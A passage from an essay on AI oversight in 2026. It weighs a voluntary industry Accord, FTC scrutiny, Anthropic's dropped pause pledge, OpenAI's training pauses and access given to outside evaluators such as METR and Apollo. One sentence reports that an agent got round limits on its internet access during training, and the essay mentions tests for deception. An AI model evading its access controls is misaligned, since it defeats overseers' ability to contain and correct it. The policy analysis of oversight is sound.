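Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. The companies have since accepted some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim for the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027.

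The Accord is close to the mixture of industry standards and self-regulation that More recommended in place of a "Department of AI", so the next few months will be a useful test of his view. It covers training, which the European law mostly leaves out. Its weak point is that each company hires its own auditor and appoints its own committee. If the board ignores a problem an auditor finds, the Accord gives nobody outside the company a right to know about it or intervene.

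The companies have some reason to behave, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, is investigating several of them and can compel testimony and documents. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned companies not to use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors. Libertarians expected regulators to overlook this danger, but Ferguson raised it himself while enforcing existing law against the largest firms. The case does not yet show regulatory capture, though the libertarians would have a better argument if it collapsed or ended in a mild settlement.

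### Companies that pause

Weak regulators would matter less if companies reliably stopped when their models became too dangerous. Anthropic used to promise, in its published rules for handling dangerous models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

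Anthropic, the company with perhaps the strongest public reputation for caution, gave up its firmest commitment because others might not match it, as Hibbard and Hughes would have expected. Anthropic can argue that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful developer, and this may be true. But that argument supports a rule that binds everyone, which a company cannot provide by itself. Yudkowsky's early hope that the best projects would hold themselves to a high standard also looks weaker.

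In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access during training, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over fears that safeguards would not be enough for future models, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

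These decisions cost money, and no regulator ordered them, so they are evidence for the libertarian view that companies have their own reasons to avoid disaster. But each pause followed an incident or an alarming internal result, and OpenAI decided when to end it. By about the middle of November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the British test network in roughly a third of the time its predecessor needed. OpenAI may well have fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1, but outsiders have to take its word for that, just as Hughes complained they would have to take a small team's word about its Friendly AI.

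### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies' most promising offer is to admit independent evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed them in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

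Anthropic went further in October, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted information. Developers had more control earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they gave access to their best internal models but approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

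Hughes left open how anyone could appeal when officials remove details from a scientific paper. This arrangement partly answers that question, since METR's right to object in public is at least a rudimentary appeal. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the same reason for secrecy that Hughes did, that some details could help malicious people, and adds commercial sensitivity.

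OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four outside groups. Apollo will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI can withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assessment will cover less than METR had proposed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the four groups were good choices and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded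 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

The two companies made nearly the same promise within days of each other but kept it to different degrees. A legal standard would have set one level of access for both, which is the simplest argument for Hughes's side. The evaluators, however, are the sort of specialists Yudkowsky wanted to rely on in 2001, who understand the subject and persuade developers up close. A government that wanted inspectors now would probably have to hire them from these groups or pay the groups to do the work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who sees funding as the main unanswered question. Public money would free evaluators from depending on the companies they judge, though More would warn that a public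 agency can come to depend on those companies too.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access, resources or influence over a company's decisions. Evaluators at Anthropic have good access but modest resources, with six people examining one of the largest AI developers in the world. On influence, METR has gained the right to inspect and publish, but neither company has said that an evaluator could stop a training run.

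Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Hibbard counted on whistle-blowers to expose secret AI projects. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, an evaluator who can interview only staff OpenAI selects is unlikely to hear from those colleagues.
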